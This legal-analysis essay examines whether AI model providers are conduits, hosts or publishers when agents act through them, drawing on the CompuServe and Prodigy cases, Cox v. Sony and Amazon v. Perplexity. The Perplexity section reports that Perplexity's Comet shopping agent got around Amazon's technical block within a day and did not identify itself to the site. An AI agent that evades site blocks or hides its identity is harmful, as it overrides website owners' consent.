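# Are AI Model Providers Conduits, Hosts or Publishers When Agents Act Through Them?

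## How an agent acts through a model, and the three legal roles

Intermediary liability rules determine when a service is legally responsible for what other people do or say through it. Courts and legislatures developed these rules for telephone companies, booksellers, internet access providers and web forums. Model providers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google now act as intermediaries in a new way. They train foundation models (large general-purpose AI models) and sell access to them through a model API, the interface other software uses to send text or data to a model and receive its output.

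Much of that other software consists of agents. An agent is a program that calls a model repeatedly and carries out the actions the model chooses, such as sending a message or running code. The agent developer builds the program, and the operator, a person or firm, runs it and sets its task. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) compares plain language models to copilots, which produce content on request, and agents to autopilots, which act towards a goal with little supervision. Kolt's opening example is a product called Operator, released by OpenAI in January 2025, which typed, clicked and scrolled in a web browser to order groceries, book flights and reserve restaurant tables.

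Internet law has three established roles that could apply to a model provider when an agent harms someone: conduit, host and publisher. Each role is based on assumptions about what the service in the middle does, so this section starts with what passes between the machines.

### One booking, call by call

Suppose Maria runs an agent on her laptop and asks it to book a table for four at an Italian restaurant on Friday at seven. The agent's developer has given it two tools, which are pieces of ordinary code that the model can request by name. One searches a booking site for free tables and the other reserves a table.

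The laptop first sends the model provider a request containing the developer's standing instructions, Maria's sentence, and the name, purpose and arguments of each tool. The model's reply is a short block of structured data with the name of the search tool and the arguments to use (Italian, four people, Friday, 19:00). Nothing has yet happened outside the laptop and the provider's servers. The developer's program then reads the block and contacts the booking site, which sends back a list of restaurants.

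The program then makes a second request to the provider, containing everything from the first plus the model's reply and the list. This time the model returns a call to the reservation tool, naming one restaurant, and the program sends that reservation to the site. The program sends the confirmation to the model in a third request, and the model replies in ordinary prose that the table is booked. The loop stops because this reply contains no tool call. The laptop has made three requests to the model provider and two to the booking site, and the provider has had no contact with the booking site.

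The large providers describe this loop in nearly the same terms. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states that "The model never runs anything on its own." OpenAI's *Function calling* describes five steps, and the customer's application executes the call in the third. Microsoft's *Use the functions tool*, which covers models sold through Microsoft's cloud, leaves the developer to decide how and where a function runs.

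A developer can also set things up differently, in ways that matter for liability. Anthropic offers tools for web search, web page retrieval and code execution that run on its own servers, where one customer request may trigger several searches before an answer comes back. If Maria's agent had used that search tool, Anthropic's servers would have run the search. The arrangement for shell commands, file editing and control of a browser or desktop is intermediate: the customer's machine does the work, but Anthropic publishes the tool formats and has optimised the model on thousands of successful runs with exactly those formats. The clicks come from Maria's laptop, through controls that Anthropic designed and trained the model to use. Anthropic reports that the vast majority of tool traffic uses tools that customers define and run themselves. The customer's code therefore carries out most agent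 actions, but not all.

### What the provider can and cannot see

By the third call, the provider has received a full transcript: the task, the available tools, both of the model's choices, and whatever the program reported back. That is more than a telephone company learns about a call. But Anthropic notes that the model receives only the customer's description of a tool and the result the customer returns, never the code behind it, so a tool called "reserve table" might actually post a message on a forum. The program could also ignore the model's tool call, change the restaurant, or ask Maria to approve the booking first, and the provider would learn of this only if the program reported it.

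A provider may also process text without being able to review it later. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days, and these may include prompts, responses and the outputs of classifiers, which automatically score content for signs of misuse. Approved business customers can choose Zero Data Retention, which keeps their content out of those logs. The model still processes their text to answer, and OpenAI still scans uploaded images for child sexual abuse material, but OpenAI loses most of its ability to look back over a customer's calls and connect them.

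Seeing each request in isolation matters little for a restaurant booking, but it can be decisive for misuse, because a harmful project may consist of requests that each look harmless. In *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), Axios reported an example from Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy: somebody asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access, or what security tools can detect, in a later one. OpenAI was testing a system that would send it a narrow safety signal without exposing the underlying text, while Anthropic had required 30 days of retention for its most capable models. Anthropic expected customers to dislike this policy but considered it essential against attacks spread over several requests.

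Customers disliked it. Within a fortnight Anthropic was backing away, according to Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, and promised a system that would eventually give customers the privacy of zero retention. OpenAI also reserves the right to withdraw zero retention from a particular customer, with notice, when it reasonably needs to investigate or prevent severe risks.

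A cloud company that resells the model adds another layer. On Bedrock, Amazon's service for selling other companies' models, AWS's *Data retention* describes a mode named "none", in which Amazon neither stores requests and responses durably nor shares them with the model provider. When Anthropic's retention rule came in, AWS listed Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 as available only to customers who agreed to share data with the provider. How much a model provider knows about an agent therefore depends partly on commercial terms that the provider, the reseller and the customer negotiate. The liability of hosts and distributors depends on what they know, so these terms matter legally in a way that a telephone company's equipment never did.

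### The parties in the chain

Maria's booking involves up to six parties, and a single company may be several of them. OpenAI, for example, both trained the model and built the agent for its Operator product.

| Party | In the booking | What it has in front of it |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Runs the model that chose the restaurant | The text of each request, for as long as its retention terms allow |
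| Cloud reseller (if any) | Passes requests to a copy of the model in its own cloud | The same text, which it may or may not share with the provider |
| Agent developer | Wrote the loop and the two tools | The code, and any logs it collects |
| Operator | Maria, who set the task | The task, the outcome, and the agent's activity if she looks |
| Website acted upon | The booking site | Two requests from Maria's laptop |
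| Person affected | The restaurant owner, who holds a table for her | A name and a time |

The person affected by an agent's action usually knows the least about how it was carried out. If the agent reserved tables at thirty restaurants, each owner would see a booking in Maria's name and have no way to tell which model or which company's program was used to make it.

The table has no row for the agent itself. Air Canada once argued that its customer-service chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, but a Canadian tribunal held the airline to what the chatbot had promised. In *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?*, Schneier and Sanders (2026) draw the general lesson that an AI agent is the agent of whoever deploys it, and that the law should treat it that way. On that view, Maria, or the firm in her position, would be responsible, but it remains unclear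 what the company whose model chose the action owes the restaurant owner.

Such a company may be liable for its own wrong (primary liability) or for helping or profiting from another party's wrong (secondary liability). The most familiar form of secondary liability is vicarious liability, under which an employer is liable for what employees do within their jobs. Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, apply both kinds to AI agents under US law. On their account, someone who picks an agent carelessly or fails to supervise it commits a wrong of their own (negligent selection or negligent supervision). Vicarious liability depends on how much control one party has over the other, which courts judge from the contract and from what the parties do in practice.

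The fit is imperfect, because in law an agent is someone who agrees to act on another's behalf and under that person's control. Gabison and Xian conclude that today's software cannot enter such a relationship, and note that many scholars would therefore treat AI failures as product defects, for which the supplier is liable however careful it was. Users are often badly placed to spot or repair a defect, which supports this approach, but suppliers cannot foresee every use and so cannot price the risk. Gabison and Xian add that users and suppliers could share the risk by contract, but only once courts or legislators have settled who bears it by default. Even then, a contract between Maria and a software company would not bind the restaurant owner.

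### Conduit, cache, host, publisher

Intermediary rules start from what a service does with other people's information. In *Who does the DSA apply to?*, Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, gives short definitions taken from the EU's Digital Services Act.

A mere conduit transmits information that a customer supplies, or provides access to a network. Internet access providers, virtual private networks and direct messaging services are examples. In EU law, a conduit is not liable for the information it carries, regardless of what it knows about it, provided that it does not alter the information or choose the recipient. Schneier and Sanders use the older example of the phone company, which is not liable for the conversations it transmits, even one about committing a crime.

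A cache, such as a content delivery network, also transmits material, but it automatically keeps temporary copies to serve to other recipients. It has to remove a copy once it learns that the original has been taken down. The legal term has little to do with the "prompt caching" that model providers sell, which briefly stores a customer's processed text to make that customer's next calls cheaper. Disputes over AI rarely involve caches, so the usual list has three roles rather than four.

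A host stores information at a customer's request. Coimisiún na Meán lists cloud services, app stores, online marketplaces and social media as hosts. A host is usually liable only if it knows that something it stores is illegal and fails to act. The 1999 English libel case *Godfrey v Demon* shows how knowledge changes a host's position. Demon Internet, an access provider, kept a defamatory posting on its news server after the man it defamed asked for its removal. Nobody disputed that Demon could have deleted it. The man claimed damages only for the period after 17 January 1997, when his request reached the company. The judge struck out Demon's defence, which relied on a statute protecting those who did not know, and had no reason to believe, that they were contributing to a defamatory publication.

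A publisher is legally responsible for content as its own. A newspaper is the standard example, and it cannot excuse a libel by saying that it was only quoting someone. US libel law also recognizes distributors, such as bookshops, libraries and newsstands, which are liable only if they know or have reason to know what is in the publications they handle. The distributor is the American forerunner of the host, although "reason to know" is a looser test than actual knowledge.

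Some parts of a model service fit these roles easily. When OpenAI stores a customer's files, or keeps the state of a conversation so the agent can resume it, it is storing information at a customer's request. The model's output is harder to classify. The model, which the provider trained, generated the call that named the restaurant, using what Maria and the developer had supplied. Neither of them wrote that call, and the provider did not carry Maria's words to the booking site.

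### CompuServe and Prodigy

In the early 1990s, when subscribers dialled in to closed networks run by single companies, American courts first had to decide whether an online service was a publisher or a distributor. *Cubby, Inc. v. CompuServe Inc.* (1991), in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, concerned Rumorville, a daily newsletter about broadcast journalism. The makers of a competing product, Skuttlebut, complained that Rumorville had called it a "new start-up scam". CompuServe carried the newsletter in its Journalism Forum, which it had hired an independent firm to manage. That firm had a contract with the newsletter's publisher, which had accepted total responsibility for the contents. CompuServe had no direct dealings with the publisher and no chance to read an issue before subscribers could.

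CompuServe accepted for the purposes of its motion that the statements were defamatory, but still won. The court compared the service to a for-profit electronic library with no more editorial control over Rumorville than a newsstand has over its stock. CompuServe could be liable only if it "knew or had reason to know" of the libel (quoted in Samson's digest, *Cubby, Inc. v. CompuServe Inc*), and the plaintiffs had no evidence that it did. Mike Godwin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, observed that the contracts mattered less than they seemed to. Using a subcontractor often shields a company, but the judge's standard did not depend on that, so the result might have been the same for a libel by an ordinary subscriber. This is mildly encouraging for model providers because it ties a distributor's protection to what it knew and controlled rather than to how many companies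 stood in between.

Four years later, the Supreme Court of New York, a trial court despite its name, decided *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995). An unidentified user of Prodigy's financial bulletin board, Money Talk, had accused the brokerage Stratton Oakmont and its president of criminal fraud. Prodigy sold itself as a family-oriented network and had compared itself to a newspaper in the national press. Its software screened every posting for offensive language, and it contracted with "Board Leaders" who enforced its content guidelines and could delete messages. Justice Stuart Ain held that all this amounted to editorial control and made Prodigy a publisher. According to *MediaLawLetter* (1995), he left the truth of the statements and the care Prodigy had taken to be decided at trial. The case never went to trial, and the Digital Media Law Project's record of it lists a news report that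 Stratton Oakmont dropped the suit after an apology.

Prodigy's filter looked for offensive words, so it would not have caught a soberly worded accusation of securities fraud. Prodigy said that it received 60,000 messages a day and could not review them by hand. This did not persuade the court, because Prodigy had made a "conscious choice" to gain the benefits of editorial control, which had "opened it up to a greater liability" than CompuServe's.

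The court said it fully agreed with the CompuServe ruling and that bulletin boards should generally be treated like bookshops and libraries. It also discussed a case about local television stations that had broadcast a network programme, *60 Minutes*. The stations had the contractual right, the time and the equipment to censor the programme, and had occasionally censored others, but they were not its publishers because they had exercised no control over it. On that reasoning, a service became a publisher by using its power to intervene, not merely by having it, so a model provider that could filter its traffic but never did would be safer than one that filtered it imperfectly.

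The two networks were more alike than the results suggest. CompuServe's forum also had a moderator, an outside firm with a contractual right to edit and delete content under CompuServe's standards. But CompuServe stayed out of the firm's work, whereas Prodigy trained its Board Leaders, supervised them and gave them a 28-page manual. Prodigy's contract said that a Board Leader was not its agent, but the judge did not treat that as decisive, remarking that "talismanic language does not determine an agency relationship". AI companies also write contracts that move responsibility to their customers, and a court that took the same approach would look at how the relationship worked in practice.

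Justice Ain considered the objection that networks would respond by giving up moderation, and answered that the market would pay them enough for a controlled service to cover the extra risk. Few people found this convincing. FIRE, an American free-speech organisation, describes the rulings together as a trap in which a platform that moderated anything became responsible for everything on it, and even a hands-off platform could be liable for whatever somebody had complained about. Representative Christopher Cox called the Prodigy decision "backward" on the floor of the House. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Section 230* (2024), the conference report on the 1996 law that became Section 230 listed overruling Prodigy as one of the law's specific purposes.

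That statute removed the Prodigy problem for words that other people write. It did not settle how to classify a service whose own model writes the words or makes the clicks, and the EU's separate exemptions for conduits and hosts were also drafted with other people's information in mind. Disputes over agents therefore keep returning to the two questions that decided the early cases. The first is whose content or act it is. An unidentified subscriber wrote every word of the disputed Money Talk posts, while Maria's reservation came from her goal, the developer's code and the model's choice. The second is what the provider knew, and whether it knew in time to respond.

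## Cox v. Sony: a conduit that knew

Record companies sued Cox Communications, which sells internet access to about 6 million American subscribers, over music piracy that it knew was happening on its connections. They had repeatedly told Cox which connections people were using, and Cox had permanently closed very few of them. EU law exempts a conduit from liability even if it knows about the infringement. American copyright law had no rule as clear, and for several years a provider in Cox's position could expect to lose.

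### Notices, warnings and 32 terminations

Copyright owners may sue the individuals who share music illegally, but there are too many for lawsuits to make much difference. Sony Music Entertainment and other labels therefore hired a firm called MarkMonitor. Its software spots illegal uploads and downloads, traces each one to an IP address (the number that identifies an internet connection) and notifies the company that supplies the connection. MarkMonitor sent Cox 163,148 notices over roughly two years, according to the US Supreme Court's *Cox Communications, Inc., et al. v. Sony Music Entertainment et al* (2026).

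Cox responded to infringement notices in steps. It warned a subscriber after the second notice. After further notices it cut the connection until the subscriber responded, and later until the subscriber called and was warned by phone. After 13 notices Cox could end the service for good, but it seldom did. The labels pointed out that in the period it had terminated 32 subscribers for infringement and hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. They also cited employees who resented the notices and wanted to protect revenue. Cox replied that its warnings and suspensions had ended 98% of the infringement identified to it. These figures come from the parties' briefs, and they could all be right if most people stop after a warning and a few carry on.

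The labels sued Cox in 2018 on two theories of secondary liability. Someone is vicariously liable for copyright infringement if they profit directly from it and have the right and ability to supervise the infringer, even without knowing of the particular infringement. A concert venue's owner, for example, can be vicariously liable for what a band plays. Contributory liability, as the lower courts then understood it, required knowing of the infringement and "materially" contributing to it. In 2019 a federal jury in Virginia found Cox liable on both theories. It also found that Cox had acted wilfully, which raises the maximum award from $30,000 to $150,000 per work. The jury awarded $1 billion for 10,017 works, or almost $100,000 each, as Stohr reported in *Cox Wins US Court Ruling Curbing Music Copyright Suits* (2026).

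In 2024 the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, overturned part of the verdict. It held that Cox was not vicariously liable, because Cox charged a flat monthly fee whatever its subscribers did online and so did not profit directly from their piracy. The court threw out the billion-dollar award and ordered a new calculation of damages. But it upheld the finding of contributory liability, reasoning that a company is liable if it supplies a product knowing that the recipient will use it to infringe. That finding was still in place when the case reached the Supreme Court.

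### The safe harbour that Cox missed

The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 (DMCA) could have spared Cox the trial. Its safe harbour for online services, section 512 of the copyright code, was a compromise between copyright owners, who feared mass copying, and technology companies, who feared not knowing when they would be liable for their users' infringement.

The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) sets out the main conditions of the safe harbour, which is open to companies that transmit material through a network and to those that store it for users, as YouTube does. Both kinds of provider must adopt, and "reasonably implement", a policy of terminating customers who repeatedly infringe. Those that store material must also run a notice-and-takedown system, through which copyright owners can report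 infringing items and have them removed. An access provider such as Cox has nothing to take down because material only passes through its network, so the condition that mattered in its case was the termination policy.

Cox had a termination policy but rarely followed through on its threats, as Lyons (2026) explains in *Sony Loss Strengthens Sony Standard in Cox ISP Copyright Decision*. For this reason, the Fourth Circuit had already denied Cox the safe harbour for the relevant period in an earlier case brought by the music company BMG.

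A provider that ignores the safe harbour's conditions breaks no law. It faces only its background liability, meaning the liability it would have had if Congress had never enacted the safe harbour. Under section 512(l), failing to qualify also does not count against a provider's argument that its conduct was not infringing, so Cox could still argue that it was not liable.

### Betamax, Grokster and the need for intent

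On 25 March 2026 all nine justices agreed that Cox was not liable for its customers' infringement. Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for seven of them, noted that the Copyright Act does not expressly make anyone liable for another person's infringement. Judges developed that liability themselves, and he declined to extend it beyond the Court's precedents. Under those precedents, he wrote, a provider is contributorily liable only if it intended customers to use its service for infringement, and a copyright owner can prove that intent only by showing that the provider induced the infringement or that its service was "tailored" to infringement.

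The tailoring test comes from *Sony v. Universal* (1984). Film studios sued Sony for selling the Betamax video recorder, which people could use to copy and sell television programmes. They could also lawfully use it to record a programme and watch it later. The lower court had found that infringement was the main or most conspicuous use of the machine. The justices ruled for Sony because the recorder was "capable of substantial noninfringing uses", even if people mainly used it to infringe. They borrowed this rule from patent law, which does not punish the seller of an ordinary article merely because some buyers use it to infringe.

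*MGM v. Grokster* (2005) supplies the inducement test. Grokster distributed software that let people exchange files directly, without a central server. The software could carry any sort of file, so it might have passed the Betamax test, but Grokster had marketed it to users of Napster, an earlier service known for pirated music. The Court held that a jury could find the company liable for encouraging infringement. Grokster had also declined to build filters, and it earned more the more people used the software. The Court treated these facts as further evidence of Grokster's purpose, but added in a footnote that failing to prevent infringement would not be enough by itself.

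Thomas applied both tests to Cox. Internet access has many lawful uses, and nobody had produced evidence that Cox promoted piracy. Its warnings, suspensions and occasional terminations all discouraged it. Thomas rejected the Fourth Circuit's theory because knowing about piracy and doing too little to stop it did not amount to intent. Ochoa (2026), in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*, a guest post on a law professor's blog, reads the majority as "seemingly" rejecting the old formula of knowledge plus material contribution.

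The parties in other cases acted as if there were little doubt about it. TorrentFreak's *Record Labels Drop Piracy Lawsuits Against Altice and Verizon* reports that within a month of the ruling, the labels had permanently dropped their suits against both access providers. They had sought more than $2.6 billion from Verizon, which they said had received over 100 notices for each of more than 500 subscribers. Potential damages in the Altice suit exceeded $1.6 billion.

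### What a safe harbour is worth

Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but objected to the majority's rule. In her view, Congress struck a balance in 1998 by giving access providers a reason to act against repeat infringers, the possibility of liability, while protecting those that took reasonable steps. The majority, she argued, had removed that possibility. An access provider could now knowingly connect a company whose website held nothing but pirated material, or sign up a customer who said another provider had just cut him off after years of piracy.

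A provider can still be liable for inducing infringement or tailoring its service to it, but Sotomayor noted that the safe harbour was never meant for those cases, because it requires the provider to reasonably implement a policy against infringement. A company that advertises itself to pirates is unlikely to have such a policy. Cox's lawyer conceded at the hearing that the safe harbour would no longer have any effect if liability were limited in this way.

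Thomas replied that the DMCA creates defences and makes nobody liable, so the existence of the defence does not prove that the liability exists. Congress had practically said so in section 512(l).

Cotropia and Gibson (2026), in *Getting Online Copyright Right*, offer history that supports him, although they think the majority misread precedent and distorted the ordinary meaning of "intent". In the 1990s, some courts had suggested that an online platform could be liable for its users' copying even if it didn't know about it. According to Cotropia and Gibson, Congress wanted to protect providers that met certain conditions while judges worked out the rules for everybody else. Lyons makes the related point that a legislature should be able to guard against judges expanding liability without seeming to approve the expansion.

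These arguments answer the legal question of whether the DMCA implies liability for known infringement, but they don't answer Sotomayor's point about incentives. A safe harbour gives providers a reason to meet its conditions only if they would otherwise face liability. Each time Cox terminated a subscriber it lost a monthly fee, and before the ruling it had to weigh that fee against damages of up to $150,000 a work. An access provider that does not promote piracy now has almost no risk of damages to weigh against the fee. The history in Cotropia and Gibson's defence supports her point. Providers in 1998 could not predict what courts would do, so it made sense for them to accept some conditions in return for certainty. Now that the Supreme Court has ruled in their favour, they have that certainty without accepting any conditions. Anyone drafting a safe harbour for AI companies therefore has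 to consider what liability those companies would face without it.

The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could investigate whether access providers actually drop their policies, and could then change the incentives or make some of the conditions mandatory. Providers have one reason to keep warning people, since Thomas treated Cox's warnings as evidence that it had not induced infringement.

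The law is less settled for hosts. Six days after the ruling, a federal court in California refused to dismiss a photographer's claims against Twitter, now X, which had allegedly ignored more than 100 takedown notices. Frankfurt Kurnit's *How Courts Are Starting to Apply Cox* (2026) reports that the judge distinguished Cox in a footnote, reasoning that Cox had at least tried to discourage infringement. That distinction is hard to reconcile with Thomas's statement that knowledge and insufficient action are not enough, and it may not last. Cotropia and Gibson expect hosts to argue that even specific notice no longer proves intent. If that argument succeeds, notice and takedown will lose much of its value to hosts as well.

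### Is a model API like Cox's network?

A model provider seems at first to be a good candidate for the same protection, because people use general-purpose models for many kinds of lawful work, as they do internet access. Arnold & Porter's *Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Copyright Liability in Cox* (2026), a law firm's advice to clients, concludes that an AI developer's awareness of misuse should not make it liable for what users do if it does not market, design or steer its tool towards infringement.

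A continuing relationship with customers does not remove the protection either. Sony had no further dealings with buyers after selling them a Betamax recorder, so it could not have stopped them from pirating, whereas Cox could disconnect any subscriber at any time. Lyons regards the extension of protection to services whose providers could, in theory, monitor and control their customers as the main thing the ruling adds to the Betamax decision. A model provider's relationship with its customers is closer still, since an agent cannot take its next step until the model has answered, but under the Court's test the power to cut somebody off does not create liability.

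The ruling has already changed one large case against a model provider. The New York Times and the Daily News had claimed that OpenAI and Microsoft materially contributed to infringement by people using their products. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Stein denies News Plaintiffs leave to add new contributory infringement claim* (2026) quotes the orders that followed. The newspapers gave up those claims, and Judge Sidney Stein dismissed the claims permanently. He also refused to let the newspapers add new contributory theories against Microsoft, because they had not justified the late change. Since the newspapers had abandoned their original claims, the court did not have to decide whether ChatGPT resembles an internet connection.

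Model providers resemble Cox least in who makes the copy. Suppose a shopkeeper tells an agent to design T-shirts with a famous cartoon character and put them on sale. Cox would carry the instruction, the picture and the listing unchanged, and someone else would have made the drawing. If the agent calls an image model, the drawing is made on the model provider's servers, so the character's owner can claim that the provider itself made an infringing copy. The intent test doesn't apply to that claim of direct infringement, because it concerns responsibility for what other people do.

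Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. are now making this claim against MiniMax, the Chinese company behind the video generator Hailuo AI. On 22 May 2026 a federal judge in California let the case proceed on both direct and secondary infringement, as Bloomberg Government's *Disney’s Copyright Suit Against Chinese AI Developer Advances* (2026) reported. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Disney Enterprises, Inc. v. Minimax* (2026), the studios alleged that the videos often contained costumes, backgrounds and other details that the user's prompt had not specified. An access provider does not add such details to what its users transmit. The secondary claim survived on the same reasoning as in *Grokster*, because MiniMax had advertised the service with the studios' own characters and paid Instagram users to do the same. The judge decided only that the allegations were plausible, and the studios still have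 to prove them.

In a July 2026 motion, Midjourney, which sells an image generator, argued that an online service is not contributorily liable merely because some users exploit it to infringe, according to MLex's *Midjourney moves for judgment against Disney, Warner's US copyright claims* (2026). The studios answered that Midjourney was misreading the Cox ruling, which they said does not affect claims of intentional promotion, according to Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*. Midjourney's argument works only against claims of secondary liability, because it assumes that the users are the infringers. That assumption is in dispute when the company's own model generated the picture.

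A provider's separate products can also expose it to liability when its service as a whole is lawful. Authors suing the chipmaker NVIDIA targeted a few scripts in its general toolkit for building language models, not the toolkit itself. They said the scripts existed only to download and prepare a dataset containing pirated books. In May 2026 the court found it plausible that the scripts had no lawful use and let the claim proceed, Frankfurt Kurnit reports. Model providers also ship ready-made tools for agents, and on this reasoning a court could judge a narrow tool separately from the model that calls it.

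Model providers also have finer control over use than Cox had. Thomas observed that access providers cannot tell one user of a connection from another and cannot directly control what anyone does with it. Cox's last resort was to disconnect an account, which would have cut off everyone in the household, coffee shop or hospital that shared it. A model provider can refuse one request and answer the next, or train the model to refuse a whole category of them. After Cox, this control does not create contributory liability, but it is one of the two elements of vicarious liability, an issue the Court declined to review. The other element is direct profit, and Cox avoided vicarious liability because it charged a flat fee. Model APIs usually charge by the amount of text that goes in and out, so a customer who infringes more pays more. A provider that charges this way could not rely on Cox's flat-fee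 defense, though a court might still find the profit too indirect because lawful text costs the same.

### Outside copyright

The ruling covers only copyright. Lyons, who welcomes it, says it creates no general requirement of intent for claims against intermediaries. Even trademark law, which is closely related, keeps an older and potentially broader rule, according to Law360's *Cox, Hikma Rulings Set Stage For Trademark Liability Fights*. Someone whom an agent defrauds, or whose server it breaks into, will usually have no copyright claim, but might sue the provider for negligence, which does not require intent, or for aiding and abetting the operator.

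Sotomayor's opinion is a better guide to aiding and abetting than the majority's because she took her reasoning from two recent cases in other fields. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), victims of terrorism sued social media companies that had carried and recommended Islamic State propaganda. They lost because they had not shown that the companies gave those accounts special treatment or meant to help the attack. In *Smith & Wesson v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025), Mexico sued American gun makers over weapons that reached drug cartels. The gun makers knew that some dealers were selling illegally, but Mexico lost because it had not plausibly alleged that they knew which ones, and the guns went through distributors they did not control.

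Sotomayor would have applied the same principles to Cox and still ruled in its favor, because each notice identified an internet connection but not the person using it. She compared the regional internet companies that buy access from Cox to the gun distributors. An agent developer with thousands of users behind one API account is in a similar position, as is a cloud company that resells a model without sharing prompts and outputs with the model provider. In those arrangements, the model provider may know as little about the wrongdoer as Cox did.

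A provider that deals directly with the operator and keeps logs can know far more than Cox did. Its records may show a single account, the text of every request, and the name of the company whose server the agent is trying to enter. Under the common-law rule that Sotomayor cited, a court can infer intent when someone acts knowing that harm is substantially certain to follow. Her example was a person who hands over a gun knowing that the recipient will shoot somebody with it. The notices Cox received did not give it that kind of knowledge. It is an open question whether a court could infer intent when a model provider has such knowledge and answers the agent's next request.

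## Amazon v. Perplexity: whose act is an agent's act?

The record companies wanted to hold Cox liable for its subscribers' copying. Amazon instead claimed that Perplexity, an AI company whose agent shopped on Amazon's site for Perplexity's customers, had itself entered Amazon's computers without permission. On 4 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, held that Amazon would probably fail to prove this because it was the shopper who had entered them.

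### How Comet shopped

Perplexity's browser, Comet, runs on the customer's own computer, as Chrome does. It has an optional agent, which the court called the Assistant. When someone asks the Assistant to find a product on Amazon, it captures images of the page on the screen and uploads them to Perplexity's servers, which send back the next step to take. The browser exchanges data with Amazon in the ordinary way. The court wrote that the Assistant "cannot operate wholly independently" (quoted in Chat GPT Is Eating the World, *9th Circuit reverses injunction*), because it needs both the user's request and Perplexity's instructions. Maria's restaurant booking was set up the same way.

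According to Retail Insight Network, Amazon's complaint about Perplexity's shopping tools goes back to November 2024, before Comet came out, and a feature called "Buy with Pro", which placed orders through Amazon accounts that Perplexity managed. Amazon says it first detected Comet in August 2025. It put up a technical barrier on 19 August, and within 24 hours Perplexity released a version that got round it, as PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace* recounts from the complaint. Perplexity also declined to announce the agent in Comet's user-agent string, the short text a browser sends to identify itself. Doing so would have let Amazon recognise the agent and block it.

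Amazon (2025) followed with a cease-and-desist letter on 31 October, complaining that Comet gave customers a worse service, for instance by not offering to add a purchase to a delivery already on its way. It also objected that Perplexity's terms let the company collect passwords and payment details while disclaiming responsibility for their security. Amazon sued in November.

### The March injunction and Power Ventures

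Amazon relied mainly on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the federal anti-hacking statute, which carries criminal penalties and lets victims sue. A company suing over this kind of intrusion must show that the defendant intentionally accessed a protected computer without authorisation or beyond its authorisation, obtained information, and caused losses of at least $5,000 within a year.

On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney, in the federal trial court in San Francisco, granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, an order that applies while a case continues. She thought the question was close, but found strong evidence that Perplexity had entered customers' password-protected accounts without Amazon's authorisation. In her view the customers' permission was not enough, as Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* explains.

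That reasoning came from *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016). Power Ventures ran a website that gathered people's social-network accounts in one place. With its users' consent, it caused promotional messages to go out through Facebook, and it continued after Facebook sent a cease-and-desist letter and tried to block it. The Ninth Circuit held that the users' consent was not enough once Facebook had withdrawn its own. The court compared the company to a man who borrows a friend's key to a safe deposit box and brings a shotgun to the bank, which can throw him out despite the friend's permission. Perplexity had also received a letter and bypassed a barrier.

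The injunction never took effect because the Ninth Circuit paused it on 17 March, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026). At the June hearing, the judges seemed unconvinced by Perplexity's comparison between a prompt to Comet and a search in Safari or Chrome, according to Bloomberg Law's *Perplexity’s Bid for AI Bot Access to Amazon Raises Eyebrows* (2026).

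### How the Ninth Circuit got to the user

The three-judge panel, in an opinion by Judge Milan Smith, based its decision on the first element, access. The Supreme Court had defined access as entering a computer system, or a particular part of one, in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the case of a police officer who misused a database he had permission to search. So the judges asked who had entered Amazon's system.

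The judges first looked for direct contact between Perplexity's servers and Amazon's and found none. Only the browser exchanges data with a website's server. Perplexity's servers received screenshots of pages that Amazon had already delivered to the shopper. The judges credited the *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), filed in support of Perplexity, with the clearest account of the system.

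Amazon argued, in effect, that Perplexity entered through the Assistant, since Perplexity's servers were telling it where to go. Perplexity compared the Assistant to the browser feature that fills in a saved address. The court said that the CFAA applies to "whoever" accesses a computer, which means a person, and that the Assistant, however advanced, is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". It held that the user accesses Amazon with the tool's help. According to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026), the court said that receiving screenshots and sending instructions do not "by themselves" amount to entry by Perplexity.

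The word "whoever" rules out the Assistant as the one who entered, but it doesn't rule out Perplexity, the company Amazon was suing, because a corporation counts as a person under the statute. A tool can also serve two parties at once. The shopper chose the task and Perplexity's servers chose the clicks, so calling the Assistant a tool fits Amazon's account as well as Perplexity's. The court distinguished the two accounts by the route of the data, which ran between Amazon and the shopper's machine and never reached Perplexity's.

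The court used the same fact to deal with earlier cases. *Power Ventures* was mostly about authorisation, and the judges had assumed access without much analysis. Cooley adds that Power Ventures' own systems had put messages on Facebook without first going through a user's machine. In *Meta v. BrandTotal* (2022), by contrast, a trial court found no access by a browser extension that passively collected data Meta had already sent to its users. The Assistant did more than collect data, but the law firm Ropes & Gray reads the opinion as treating the two alike because in both cases the company's servers did not communicate with the site.

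The judges also relied on the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve real ambiguity in a criminal statute in the defendant's favour. If Perplexity had illegally accessed Amazon's computers, shoppers who asked the Assistant to buy something might have committed a crime by helping, and the judges doubted that Congress had meant that.

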